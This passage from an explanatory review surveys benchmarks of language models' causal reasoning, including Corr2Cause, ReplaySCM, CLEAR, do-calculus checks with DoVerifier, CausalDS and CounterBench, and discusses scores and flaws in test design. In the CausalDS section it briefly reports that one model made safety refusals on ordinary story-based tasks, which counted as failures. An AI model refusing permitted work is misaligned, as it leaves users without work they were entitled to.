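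The improvement didn't depend on particular letters, since PaLM 2 did just as well when Sgouritsa and colleagues changed the letters in their worked examples but not in the test questions. They also report nearly 100% accuracy on questions with two to four variables and a drop with five or six. The high figure means little, because none of the test questions with two or four variables had a valid hypothesis, so always answering "no" would have scored 100% on them. PC-SubQ contains only the first of Meek's rules listed above, so even a model that followed it perfectly would leave some arrows undecided, such as S → R in the third rule.

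In July 2025, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested reasoning models on the task. With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 66.3% and DeepSeek-R1 reached 64.6%, about twice the best score from 2023. When the researchers split the task into four prompts, one for each stage, the scores rose to 83.8% and 79.8%.

Even the single prompt tells the model it is an expert in the PC algorithm, instructs it to use the algorithm and lists the steps: skeleton, v-structures, Meek's rules, hypothesis. The results therefore don't show that the models found the method by themselves. GPT-4 in 2023 had none of this help, so the difference between 29% and 66% reflects a newer kind of model, room to reason and step-by-step instructions.

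The gain from using four prompts also has more than one possible explanation. The staged prompts spell out rules that the single prompt only names, for example that any statement of independence between two variables removes their link. A program also tidied each answer before passing it on and prompted the model again if the format was wrong. The models also wrote more with four prompts than with one, with the average per question rising from about 4,000 tokens to 11,000 for o3-mini and from about 8,000 to 25,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

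### Results from 2026

In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these explanations. In their baseline, the model gets an outline of the PC algorithm and answers in one turn. In their method, the model first fills in a form with the skeleton, the separating sets, the v-structures, and the directed and undirected links. In a second turn, it gets the form back and checks the hypothesis against it. The table compares F1 on Corr2Cause for the one-turn and two-turn methods.

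| Model | One prompt | Task split up | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 48.6% | 65.3% | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6% | 79.8% | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 83.8% | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.2% | 59.6% | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.5% | 86.5% | Sun and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.4% | 87.4% | Sun and colleagues |
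| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4% | 88.6% | Sun and colleagues |

The stronger 2026 models do about as well with one prompt as o3-mini did with four. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, are averages of three runs, and its one-prompt score ranged from 74.6% to 81.0% across those runs. The gains for Gemma and GPT-5.4-mini are smaller than that range and come from single runs.

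The gain seems to come from writing down the graph, since an extra turn alone did not produce it. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote its analysis as prose in the first turn and answered in the second, its F1 was 67.6%, compared with 73.0% for a single turn in the same experiment. The model also used the graph it was given. When the researchers hid the premise and swapped the graph for one that reversed the hypothesis's truth value, the model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases.

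The comparison has a flaw, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge. In their one-prompt instructions, they tell the model that any shared neighbour of two unlinked variables is a collider, leaving out the condition about the separating set. Following this literally would make C a collider between A and D in the four-variable example and reverse the arrow C → D. Part of the gain could therefore come from better instructions. However, a related model, Qwen3.6-27B, did no better when given the graph method's instructions in a single turn without having to write down the graph (74.5%, against 75.9%).

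GPT-5.4-mini could hardly have scored 85.4% by following the faulty rule in the instructions, so it must usually have applied the correct rule from its own knowledge. This is better evidence that the model had learned a formal rule than a high score with correct instructions would have been.

Performance still depends heavily on the instructions. Replacing the description of the PC algorithm with a bare request for a causal analysis lowered the graph method's F1 on Qwen3.5-27B from 86.4% to 36.2%. The reported scores imply that the model then accepted only 42 of the 180 valid hypotheses, along with 10 invalid ones. The lower score doesn't establish that the model didn't know the algorithm, because the deleted text also mentioned faithfulness and explained what kind of graph to write down. A cautious reasoner without that information would also reject too many valid hypotheses.

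Other open models still score low. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.0% for Qwen3-8B, 34.5% for Qwen3-32B and 33.3% for Olmo3.1-32B before any causal training. These are presumably F1 scores, since always answering "no" would give a much higher accuracy. Qwen3-32B is slightly larger than Qwen3.5-27B but scores less than half as much. It is an older model, and the paper compares models on seven benchmarks, so it probably did not include a recipe for this one.

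Being able to reason at length also matters, at least for capable models. Sun and colleagues first used a software setting that forced GPT-5.4-mini to fill in the form. Its reasoning on six-variable questions fell from roughly 5,000 tokens to 800, and its F1 was 74.7%. Without the setting, it reasoned at length again and its F1 was 88.6%. But Qwen3.5-9B did better with its long reasoning switched off, which suggests that long reasoning can lead a weak model away from a correct answer.

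Corr2Cause has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its questions in training. Two results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the high scores. Reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C become Z, Y and X, lowered the one-prompt F1 of Qwen3.5-27B only from 73.0% to 72.3%. The researchers also wrote new questions about graphs with seven variables, more than any in Corr2Cause. On these questions, writing down the graph gave an F1 of 91.9% for random graphs and 88.7% for graphs derived from a medical network with its names removed.

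On the same seven-variable questions, the one-prompt method's scores fell to 28.4% and 15.4%. Half of the hypotheses were valid, so always answering "yes" would have scored 67%. The model missed more than four in five of the valid hypotheses. These were pilot tests of one model family, but they suggest that good results on six variables do not carry over to larger graphs unless the model keeps an orderly record of its work.

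*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) argues that such failures are built into how models learn. But its central example requires telling a chain from a fork, which no reasoner could do from correlations alone.

### Recovering mechanisms from interventions

A Corr2Cause answer is a single yes or no, and a model can get it right with a partly wrong graph. A harder test is to ask for the whole causal model. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) does this with systems of six to ten variables, each either 0 or 1. Three variables have no causes within the system. Each of the others follows a hidden rule built from logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not", for example "X4 is 1 exactly when X2 is 1 and X6 is 0". The names X1, X2 and so on are in random order, so the numbering gives no clue to what causes what.

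The model receives about ten tables of data, most of which record what happened when the experimenter set one or more variables from outside. These interventions can distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. The model must write a rule for every variable that has causes. A program then runs these rules on the tables shown and on eight new tables with different interventions. Any rules that reproduce the data count as correct, however the model phrases them.

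A wrong rule can fit every table shown. For example, if X6 is 0 in all of them, the rule "X4 equals X2" fits as well as the true one, but it fails when a new intervention sets X6 to 1. The results table gives the share of problems in which each system fitted every table shown, and the share in which it also predicted every new one. In the easier version, the model gets a list of the variables with causes before their effects, while the harder version hides this order.

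| System | Order given: fits shown tables | Order given: also predicts new ones | Order hidden: fits shown tables | Order hidden: also predicts new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 34.4% | 62.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 29.2% | 41.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 26.0% | 18.4% | 12.0% |
| Symbolic search program | 98.0% | 59.6% | 90.0% | 53.6% |

The search program, which is not a language model, indicates how well a solver can do with the data. It almost always found rules that fitted the tables shown, but only about 60% of its solutions predicted all the new tables. In many problems, more than one set of rules fits the evidence, so 100% is not a realistic target. GPT-5.4 scored a little over half as high as the search program.

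To remove this ambiguity, Batzoglou added tables to 100 of the problems until none of the wrong solutions found so far fitted. Every language-model solution that fitted the enlarged set of tables then also predicted all the new tables. In the remaining failures, the models found no rules that fitted, and these failures were still more common when the order was hidden.

The models' answers were often nearly correct. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 identified which variables depend on which with an F1 of 89%, but it got the complete set of dependencies right in only 28% of its valid answers. This matters because one wrong parent can make a prediction wrong. When GPT-5.4 was also not told which variables had no causes, it solved 2% of the problems.

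Models did much better when they started from a correct solution. In another version of the task, they received rules that fitted the tables shown and had to find a different set that fitted equally well, and an intervention that would distinguish the two sets. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 96% of these problems with the order given and 84% with it hidden. It could reason about a causal model and change it consistently, but had much more trouble building one from data.

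Batzoglou tested the models without tools between February and April 2026, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at a medium reasoning setting. A model that could write and run code might program the search, so the scores measure what these models could work out in text. GPT-5.4 produced a complete and correct causal model in roughly one problem out of three.

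## Can models apply causal rules to a given graph?

In *ReplaySCM*, GPT-5.4 did much better when it started from a finished causal model than when it had to build one. When a test states the graph in the question, the language model only has to work out what follows from it, such as which variables are independent or what an intervention changes. Researchers normally use software to decide whether a path is blocked, because the answer follows mechanically from the graph (*D-separation for applied researchers*, 2025). A language model's score on such questions is therefore interesting mainly as evidence about its reasoning.

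### d-separation and Markov equivalence

*CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,808 questions covering 20 tasks, with graphs of four to nine variables. The variables are named with letters in random order, so remembered facts and alphabetical order don't help. In the 120 questions on d-separation, the model has to find a set that separates two variables, pick one from a list, or decide whether a given set separates them. Another 120 questions are about Markov equivalence. In half of these, the model has to decide whether two graphs are equivalent, which means comparing their skeletons and v-structures. In the other half, it is given one graph and has to find another in the same equivalence class.

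GPT-4 averaged 60.5% over all 20 tasks, and the five other models averaged around 40%. All six beat random guessing overall, but much of their advantage came from easy tasks such as listing a graph's variables. On the two harder levels, which include d-separation and equivalence, most of the models' averages were below 40%.

One task tests only the central step of d-separation, deciding whether a set of variables blocks a particular path. GPT-4 answered 43.1% of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions correctly. Guessing would have scored about 37.5% if the multiple-choice questions had four options each. Adding the definition of a blocked path to the prompt raised GPT-4's score to 56.9%, so part of its problem was not having the rule. But the definition lowered Gemini Pro's score from 45.8% to 36.1% and InternLM2-Math's from 36.1% to 18.1%, so those two models evidently could not use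 the rule even when it was in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a model which understands causal graphs should not do better on a task than on the simpler tasks that task depends on. Most of the models did, which might mean that they relied on spurious cues. The evidence is weak because several comparisons use only 24 to 36 questions per task, and a score based on so few can easily be ten points off by chance.

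Dai and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent direct test of d-separation. Their test set includes 300 questions on whether two variables are independent, sometimes given others. The graphs have three to ten variables with shuffled names such as X0 and X1. Another 300 questions are about Markov blankets. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once we know their values, no other variable helps to predict it. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

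| Model | Independence | Markov blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.0% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 95.8% |
| Olmo3-7B | 64.8% | 70.0% |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.0% | 52.0% |

Every model did better on Markov blankets than on independence, probably because finding a blanket only requires looking at a variable's immediate surroundings, while testing independence requires checking every path between two variables. The two smallest Qwen models scored close to chance on independence.

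GPT-5.4-mini's 36% is harder to explain. The model answered only 100 questions of each kind, but 36% is too far below 50% to be the result of random guessing. It must have leaned towards one answer or often failed to answer in the expected form. Ignorance of the rule is an unlikely explanation, given how well the model did on Corr2Cause when it could reason at length. Dai and colleagues tested all the models with extra reasoning switched off, so the scores are weak evidence of what a reasoning model can do.

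No published study appears to have tested d-separation on a current frontier model with its reasoning switched on. CLEAR seems to be the most recent direct test of Markov equivalence between two given graphs. Corr2Cause gives indirect evidence on both, since a model is unlikely to identify the right equivalence class reliably unless it handles colliders correctly. Fine-tuned models have also been tested. For example, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 82% on chains of 7 to 15 variables in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Causal Axioms (Axiomatic Training)*.

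Models can also apply the collider rule to probabilities without naming it. Dettki, Lake and colleagues asked people and four models to estimate the probability of one variable in a collider graph, given the values of others. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers, but GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude were often closer than people to the answers probability theory prescribes.

### Choosing variables to adjust for

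Many uses of d-separation come down to choosing an adjustment set, the variables one must hold fixed to estimate the effect of X on Y from observational data. *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) gives Pearl's definition of a valid back-door adjustment set, which has two conditions:

1. The set contains no descendants of X.
2. After deleting every arrow out of X, the set d-separates X from Y.

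With those arrows gone, all paths still open between X and Y start with an arrow into X. These are the back-door paths, which create a correlation between X and Y that isn't due to X's effect on Y.

Suppose X affects Y only through M (X → M → Y), and the only back-door path is X ← A → B → Y. Then {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all valid adjustment sets. The set {A, M} blocks the back-door path but is not valid, because M is a descendant of X. Holding M fixed would block the effect we want to measure.

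A common way to improve a model's answers is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer, but this can fail when a question has several right answers. If ten attempts at this example produced {A} three times, {B} twice, {A, B} once and the empty set four times, six of the ten answers would be valid, but the invalid empty set would win the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) reports that on graphs with six variables, a small model's proposals were so scattered that no single set stood out. This did not affect a program that checked each proposal against the definition. An earlier grading program was not used in the study because it did not enforce the condition about descendants, so it would have accepted {A, M}.

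Dai and colleagues avoid the difficulty by asking only whether a given set is valid. Even so, with extra reasoning off, Qwen3-32B scored 67.0%, Olmo3.1-32B 51.3% and GPT-5.4-mini 33.0%. The three models scored 71.9%, 54.7% and 36.0%, respectively, on questions about whether an effect can be calculated from observational data.

### Predicting what an intervention changes

An intervention on a variable cuts the arrows into it, which breaks every causal path that uses those arrows. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) test whether models can apply this rule. They describe a graph in words and ask whether one variable causes another. They then describe an intervention and ask the same question about the changed graph, which the model has to work out. The "intervention effect" is 1 if the intervention breaks every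 directed path between the two variables and 0 if it makes no difference.

In the chain A → B → C, the intervention do(B=b) removes the arrow from A to B and leaves the arrow from B to C. An intervention on C removes only the arrow from B to C.

| Does… | Before | After do(B=b) | Effect | After do(C=c) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cause B? | yes | no | 1 | yes | 0 |
| A cause C? | yes | no | 1 | no | 1 |
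| B cause C? | yes | yes | 0 | no | 1 |

An intervention on A changes nothing here, because A has no incoming arrows.

The test has 22 such effects from three graphs: a single arrow, a chain and a graph with a common cause. Kasetty and colleagues phrased each effect with fifteen choices of variable names. A model gets credit only if it is right both before and after the intervention, so tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%. The table shows the range of accuracies across the eight combinations of graph and intervened variable when the variables are named with random letters.

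| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 87% |
| LLaMA-2 | 16% | 69% |

A model could get many of these effects right by ignoring the intervention and repeating its first answer. In the chain, this would work for five of the nine combinations of question and intervention. But GPT-4 didn't depend on this shortcut. In a separate set of questions with real-world names, Kasetty and colleagues used only cases where the intervention destroys the path, and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. (It did worse on some when the names matched well-known causal facts.)

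By 2024, the best models could delete the right arrows and follow the remaining ones, at least in graphs with three variables or fewer. The test doesn't show whether they could do the same in a graph with many routes between two variables.

### The rules of do-calculus

Deleting arrows shows whether an effect exists. To calculate its size from observational data, we have to turn an expression containing "do" into one without it. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for this. In each rule, Y is the outcome, X is what we have set, W is what else we have observed, and Z is the variable whose status we want to change.

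1. We may ignore an observation of Z, so that P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). The condition is that X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X.
2. We may treat setting Z as if we had merely observed it, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). The condition is the same, except that we also delete the arrows out of Z.
3. We may ignore an action on Z, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). Here we delete the arrows into X and into Z, but spare any variable in Z that is an ancestor of an observed variable in W.

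All three conditions are d-separation checks on an altered graph, so a model that can't do d-separation can't reliably use do-calculus.

For a small example, let C affect both A and B, and let A possibly affect B as well. We want the chance of B if we bring A about. Ordinary probability lets us split the cases by C:

P(B | do(A)) = Σ P(B | do(A), C) · P(C | do(A)), summing over the values of C

For the first factor, delete the arrow out of A. The only remaining path between A and B is A ← C → B, which C blocks. By rule 2, we can replace do(A) with A. For the second factor, delete the arrow into A. The only path between A and C now runs through B, which is a collider, so rule 3 lets us drop do(A). This leaves

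P(B | do(A)) = Σ P(B | A, C) · P(C)

We can estimate every term on the right from observational data. In the earlier example, where C explained the whole difference between 30% and 10%, the formula gives 0.35 · 0.5 + 0.05 · 0.5 = 20% if half of all cases have C. The same calculation without A also gives 20%, so A has no effect. A model that confused observation with intervention would report the observed difference of 20 percentage points as the effect of A.

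In many graphs, however, that mistake doesn't change the answer. If nothing confounds A and B, rule 2 applies without C, and the observed difference is the effect. Dai and colleagues call such questions "causally naive" and used rule 2 to find them. Of the questions about average effects that their program randomly generated, 73.5% were naive. Qwen3-8B answered 48.6% of the naive questions correctly, but 17.8% of the others. A benchmark that uses random graphs without filtering out naive questions can therefore make a model look much better at reasoning about interventions than it is.

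### Checking a formula by searching for a proof

Some tests score the formula a model writes, such as P(Y | X, Z), usually by comparing it with a reference formula character by character. But the derivation above shows that expressions that look different can be equal in a given graph. In *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe DoVerifier, a program that checks for this kind of equality.

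DoVerifier takes a graph, the model's formula and the reference formula. It applies the rules of do-calculus and probability to the model's formula in every permitted way, then does the same to each new formula. If it reaches the reference, the chain of steps proves that the two are equal. If it exhausts the possibilities or hits a limit on the number of steps, it rejects the answer. On more than 10,000 artificial pairs of equal formulas, each one to four steps apart, DoVerifier found a proof for every pair.

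He and colleagues then applied it to formulas that four small models wrote for questions from CLadder, which describes small causal graphs in English. They also had GPT-4o judge whether each formula was equivalent to the reference. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Model | Exact match | DoVerifier | GPT-4o as judge | Share of "wrong" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
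| Llama3.1-8B | 57% | 73% | 60% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 94% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 88% | 90% | 66% | 17% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 80% | 84% | 58% | 20% |

Most of the recovered answers needed only rule 2. The model had written an expression with "do" where the reference used plain observation, and the two were equal in that graph.

Exact matching lowered the scores and also distorted the ranking. Mistral-7B wrote the largest number of correct formulas but scored well below Gemma-7B-it and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Using GPT-4o as a judge was no better. For the last two models in the table, it accepted far fewer answers than exact matching did, so it must have rejected many formulas identical to the reference.

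These corrections apply only to scores based on formulas. Each question in Corr2Cause, and each yes-or-no question from Dai and colleagues, has a single right answer, so those published scores don't change. The gap may also be small for the best current models, which can get close to full marks on CLadder, according to He and colleagues. The gap should grow again on larger graphs, because the number of equivalent formulas rises quickly with the number of variables.

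DoVerifier's verdict is also only as reliable as the graph it uses, which may come from the model's own answer. If the model leaves out an arrow, the rules may permit steps that are invalid in the true graph, and DoVerifier can accept a wrong formula.

He and colleagues also used the graph to give the models feedback, for example that a variable in the formula lay on the causal path and should not be held fixed. After one more attempt, Llama3.1-8B rose from 73% to 93% and Gemma-7B-it from 84% to 87%. They did not compare this with asking the models to try again without feedback, so it is unclear how much the content of the feedback mattered.

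### Frontier models on CausalDS

The tests described so far used small or older models. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A program generates a causal graph, and language models turn it into a realistic story. The model under test gets the story and artificial data, and can write and run code. Some tasks need only the story, while others require an estimate from the data.

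None of the twelve models had trouble reading the graph any longer. In 17 tasks, they had to reconstruct the graph from the story, sometimes without the arrowheads. Each model did each task three times, and 606 of the 612 answers were perfect. Three of the six failures were safety refusals by Claude Fable 5.1 on a single story.

The models differed much more in how well they judged whether an effect was identifiable, meaning that the graph and observational data are enough to determine it. If it wasn't, the right response was to decline to answer. The table shows the share of tasks graded right or wrong that eight of the models passed on a "realistic" exam and a harder one, and the share they passed in all three runs.

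| Model | Realistic: average | Realistic: all three runs | Hard: average | Hard: all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 94.1% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 61.8% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 64.7% | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 64.7% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 76.5% | 65.2% | 61.9% |
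| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 41.2% | 47.4% | 32.0% |

The realistic exam has only about 34 such tasks, so one task is worth three points. Claude Fable 5.1's low score there is partly due to safety refusals, which count as failures. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues removed stories that Fable had refused in a trial run.

The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when the graph did not support this. Models that correctly answered nearly all the questions about identifiable effects declined to answer only about half of the questions about unidentifiable ones.

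In one story, for example, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating, and irrigation affects soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it, so adjusting for measured variables can't close the back-door path through permeability. Economists call the subsidy an instrument because it influences erosion only through irrigation. Instruments are a standard way to estimate effects despite hidden confounding, but they need a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The graph doesn't include such an assumption, so by the rules of the test, irrigation's effect on erosion is not identifiable.

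Leban and colleagues report that instruments accounted for most of the false claims. The error therefore looks more like a habit from applied statistics, where analysts often make the extra assumption without stating it, than a failure to read the graph. It is still an error in formal reasoning, which may use only the premises given.

GPT-6 Astra's pass rates of 96% and 90% are strong evidence that a frontier model can apply causal rules to a graph it has read from a story. However, they do not measure this ability alone, because some of the tasks also required data analysis, and a model that can run code can leave some of the work to a program.

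## Can models answer formal counterfactual questions?

A counterfactual question combines known facts about a case with an imagined change to it. To answer the question, a reasoner has to work out which facts would still hold after the change and use only those.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Consider four events and three premises. X and V together cause W, W causes Y, and V occurred. Would Y have occurred without X?

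To answer by rule, we need an equation for every variable, with 1 for "occurs" and 0 for "does not occur". If "together" means that both causes are needed, the equations are:

- X = U₁
- V = U₂
- W = X and V
- Y = W

U₁ and U₂ stand for background circumstances outside the graph, which decide whether X and V occur. The procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: use the known facts to work out the background circumstances. V occurred, so U₂ is 1.
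2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = 0 and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: calculate the remaining variables under the same circumstances. X is 0 and V is 1, so W is 0, and therefore Y is 0.

The answer is "no". But if either cause is enough by itself, the third equation becomes W = X or V. V then produces W even without X, and the answer is "yes". The graph is the same in both cases, with the arrows X → W ← V and W → Y. The word "together" suggests that both causes are needed, but it doesn't always mean that. Someone who says that smoking and asbestos together cause many lung cancers doesn't mean that all those patients were exposed to both.

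Abduction was trivial in this example. It matters more in a question that Dai and colleagues reprint from CounterBench, a test of counterfactual reasoning. Blaf causes Ziklo, and either of them causes Trune. Trune causes Vork, which causes Lumbo. Blaf has a 20% chance of occurring, and Trune did occur. Would Lumbo occur without Ziklo?

Suppose that each event occurs exactly when its stated cause does. Trune required Ziklo or Blaf, and Ziklo occurs only with Blaf, so Blaf must have occurred. If we remove Ziklo but keep Blaf, Blaf still produces Trune, which produces Vork, which produces Lumbo. The answer is "yes", which matches the test's answer.

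Two mistakes lead to the answer "no". A reasoner who skips abduction gives Blaf its original 20% chance and concludes that Lumbo would probably not occur. A reasoner who skips the action step treats the absence of Ziklo as an observation, infers that Blaf was absent too, and concludes that nothing in the chain would occur.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) applies the same standard to programs that simulate possible futures. If two simulated runs differ in their hidden background factors as well as in the action, comparing them doesn't answer a counterfactual question, even if both runs look plausible.

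Dai and colleagues chose the Blaf question as an example of ambiguity. "Blaf causes Ziklo" doesn't necessarily mean that Ziklo occurs whenever Blaf does, or only when Blaf does. Suppose Ziklo has a second, unmentioned cause that occurs half the time, independently of Blaf. The chance of Trune is then 1 − 0.8 · 0.5 = 60%, and the chance that Blaf occurred, given Trune, is 0.2 / 0.6, or one in three. Without Ziklo, Lumbo would occur only if Blaf had, so the better answer is now "no".

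Sometimes the stated facts don't settle a counterfactual question, even when the equations are clear. If either X or V is enough for W, and we know only that W occurred, we can't tell whether W would have occurred without X, because we don't know whether V occurred. *CausalT5k* (2026) therefore allows a third answer, "conditional", for such questions, while CounterBench allows only "yes" and "no".

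### CounterBench

*CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, has 1,200 questions with nonsense names. Each question has five to nine events, with 240 questions at each size. The answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no" within every question type and every size.

| Type | Questions | What the question supposes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 250 | one cause did not occur |
| Joint | 250 | two events did not occur |
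| Nested | 250 | one event did not occur and, on that assumption, neither did a second |
| Conditional | 250 | one cause did not occur, and we observed another event |
| Backdoor | 200 | one cause did not occur, and an earlier event affects both that cause and the outcome |

CounterBench's joint and nested questions require the same calculation, because in a model without chance, supposing two absences one after the other gives the same result as supposing both at once. Many questions also need no real abduction. In the printed example of a conditional question, the observed event is not an effect of the removed cause, so it stays as it was. Dai and colleagues count such questions as "causally naive", because a reasoner can answer them as questions about an intervention. CounterBench therefore mainly tests the action and prediction steps, and a high score is only limited evidence that a model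 can do abduction.

Chen, Singh and colleagues tested ten models, first with a plain prompt and then with CausalCoT, a prompt that leads the model through a formal derivation. The table shows the overall accuracy of the eight newest models.

| Model | Plain prompt | CausalCoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% |
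| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% |

With the plain prompt, only Gemini 1.5 Flash did clearly better than guessing. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B each gave the same answer to every question of the first four types, which guarantees a score of exactly 50% on a balanced test. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 24.0% on conditional questions, which is too low to be explained by chance. It may have interpreted the questions differently from the test's designers, or its replies may often have lacked a clear "yes" or "no".

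In tests by Chen, Singh and colleagues, seven of the ten models did better with CausalCoT, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku each gained more than 20 points. The three that got worse were GPT-3.5 and two even older models, one of which mostly failed to produce a usable answer. These results are more favourable than the paper's conclusion that CausalCoT brought little or no improvement for most models.

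The researchers then wrote their own five-stage prompt, CoIn. The model extracts the causal links and known values, performs abduction, action and prediction, and then checks its reasoning backwards, returning to an earlier step if it finds a contradiction. With CoIn, GPT-4o scored 89.4% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 89.9%. People scored 97.75% after calibration, so readers can agree on the answers once they know how words are used in the test.

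CoIn may have helped by giving the model a procedure, but also by telling it to write each relation as an arrow and record whether each event occurs. These instructions encourage the model to assume that causes always produce their effects, as the test's answers require. *FLEx* (2026) also leaves open whether models improved by reasoning better or by reading the questions as intended. It reports that Gemma and Qwen models did better on CounterBench when their prompt began with a short summary drawn from a few verified explanations. Four to eleven explanations were enough to produce gains across the benchmarks it used. So few could easily show a model what "causes" means in this test, though they could hardly teach it to reason.

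Backdoor questions remained the hardest. Gemini 1.5 Flash with CoIn scored 98.4% on basic questions but 74.5% on backdoor questions, and GPT-4o with CausalCoT scored 60.5% on backdoor questions but 72% to 82% on the other types. Confusing an action with an observation hurts accuracy most on backdoor questions. A model that infers from the absence of X that the cause of X was also absent will wrongly remove that cause from the scenario.

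### Why did newer models score at chance?

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, reported that much newer models do no better than guessing on CounterBench. They asked the models for one-word answers. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9%, or 50.3% with its reasoning set to medium. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3% without reasoning and 52.1% with it.

A much simpler system, a random forest, did better on CounterBench than four open models that the researchers had fine-tuned on questions from CLadder, the larger test that He and colleagues also used. A random forest is a statistical classifier that combines many small decision trees. Its only inputs here were surface features of each question, such as its length and whether it contained "not", "and" or "or". The researchers took these features from their work on CLadder. The forest scored 79.1%, and the fine-tuned models scored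 between 59.2% and 71.5%.

These results conflict with others for the same models. The table compares one-word answers with results from studies in which the models could write out some working.

| Model | One-word answer | With working | Fine-tuned on CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 75.8% (CausalCoT) | not tested |
| Olmo-3-7B | 50.4% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 50.4% | 68.3% | 71.5% |

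The figures for the two Olmo models when they show their working come from Dai and colleagues, who also report 67.6% for Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and 69.9% for Qwen3-32B. They turned off the Qwen models' long reasoning mode, but the sample replies they print still contain several steps of calculation.

For models without built-in reasoning, having to answer in one word explains most of the conflict. A chain of nine events is hard to follow without writing anything down, and GPT-4o's score of 52.2% is close to the 52.8% it got with the plain prompt in the original study. The low scores show that direct answering fails on this test, but they are little evidence of what the models can do when they can write out their reasoning.

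The prompt's one-word limit doesn't explain the results with reasoning switched on, because GPT-5.5 could then work through the problem before answering. It still scored below Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5 can answer similar questions. On 960 deterministic counterfactual questions from CLadder, Clarke and colleagues found that reasoning raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 94.0%, while the random forest scored 48.6%. They describe the two tests as very similar in design and wording.

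One possible explanation is that a model gave the same answer to every question. Always answering "no" scores 50%, and the published table gives only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how often each model said "yes". A model might do this if it took "causes" to mean only "makes more likely", because the premises would then not guarantee any answer. But a model that only allowed for unmentioned causes should still do better than chance, because many of the "yes" answers would remain certain. If V occurred and V alone is enough for W, then W occurs without X whether or not other causes exist.

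The answer key is probably not at fault, because neither the random forest nor the fine-tuned models could have predicted it if it had little to do with the questions. GPT-5.5 may have seen the questions in training, since Hugging Face's *CounterBench* listing was last updated in August 2025, before the model came out, but this should have raised its score.

Clarke and colleagues infer that the models' success on CLadder depends on patterns that do not carry over to an independent test. The random forest's results fit this account poorly. It failed on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, then scored 79.1% on CounterBench, where nearly all the questions are deterministic counterfactuals. Retraining the forest on CounterBench would explain the score, but the researchers describe the result as a transfer from CLadder. Their caption also calls the test "CounterBench Alpha", which might be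 a different version, although it too has 1,200 questions.

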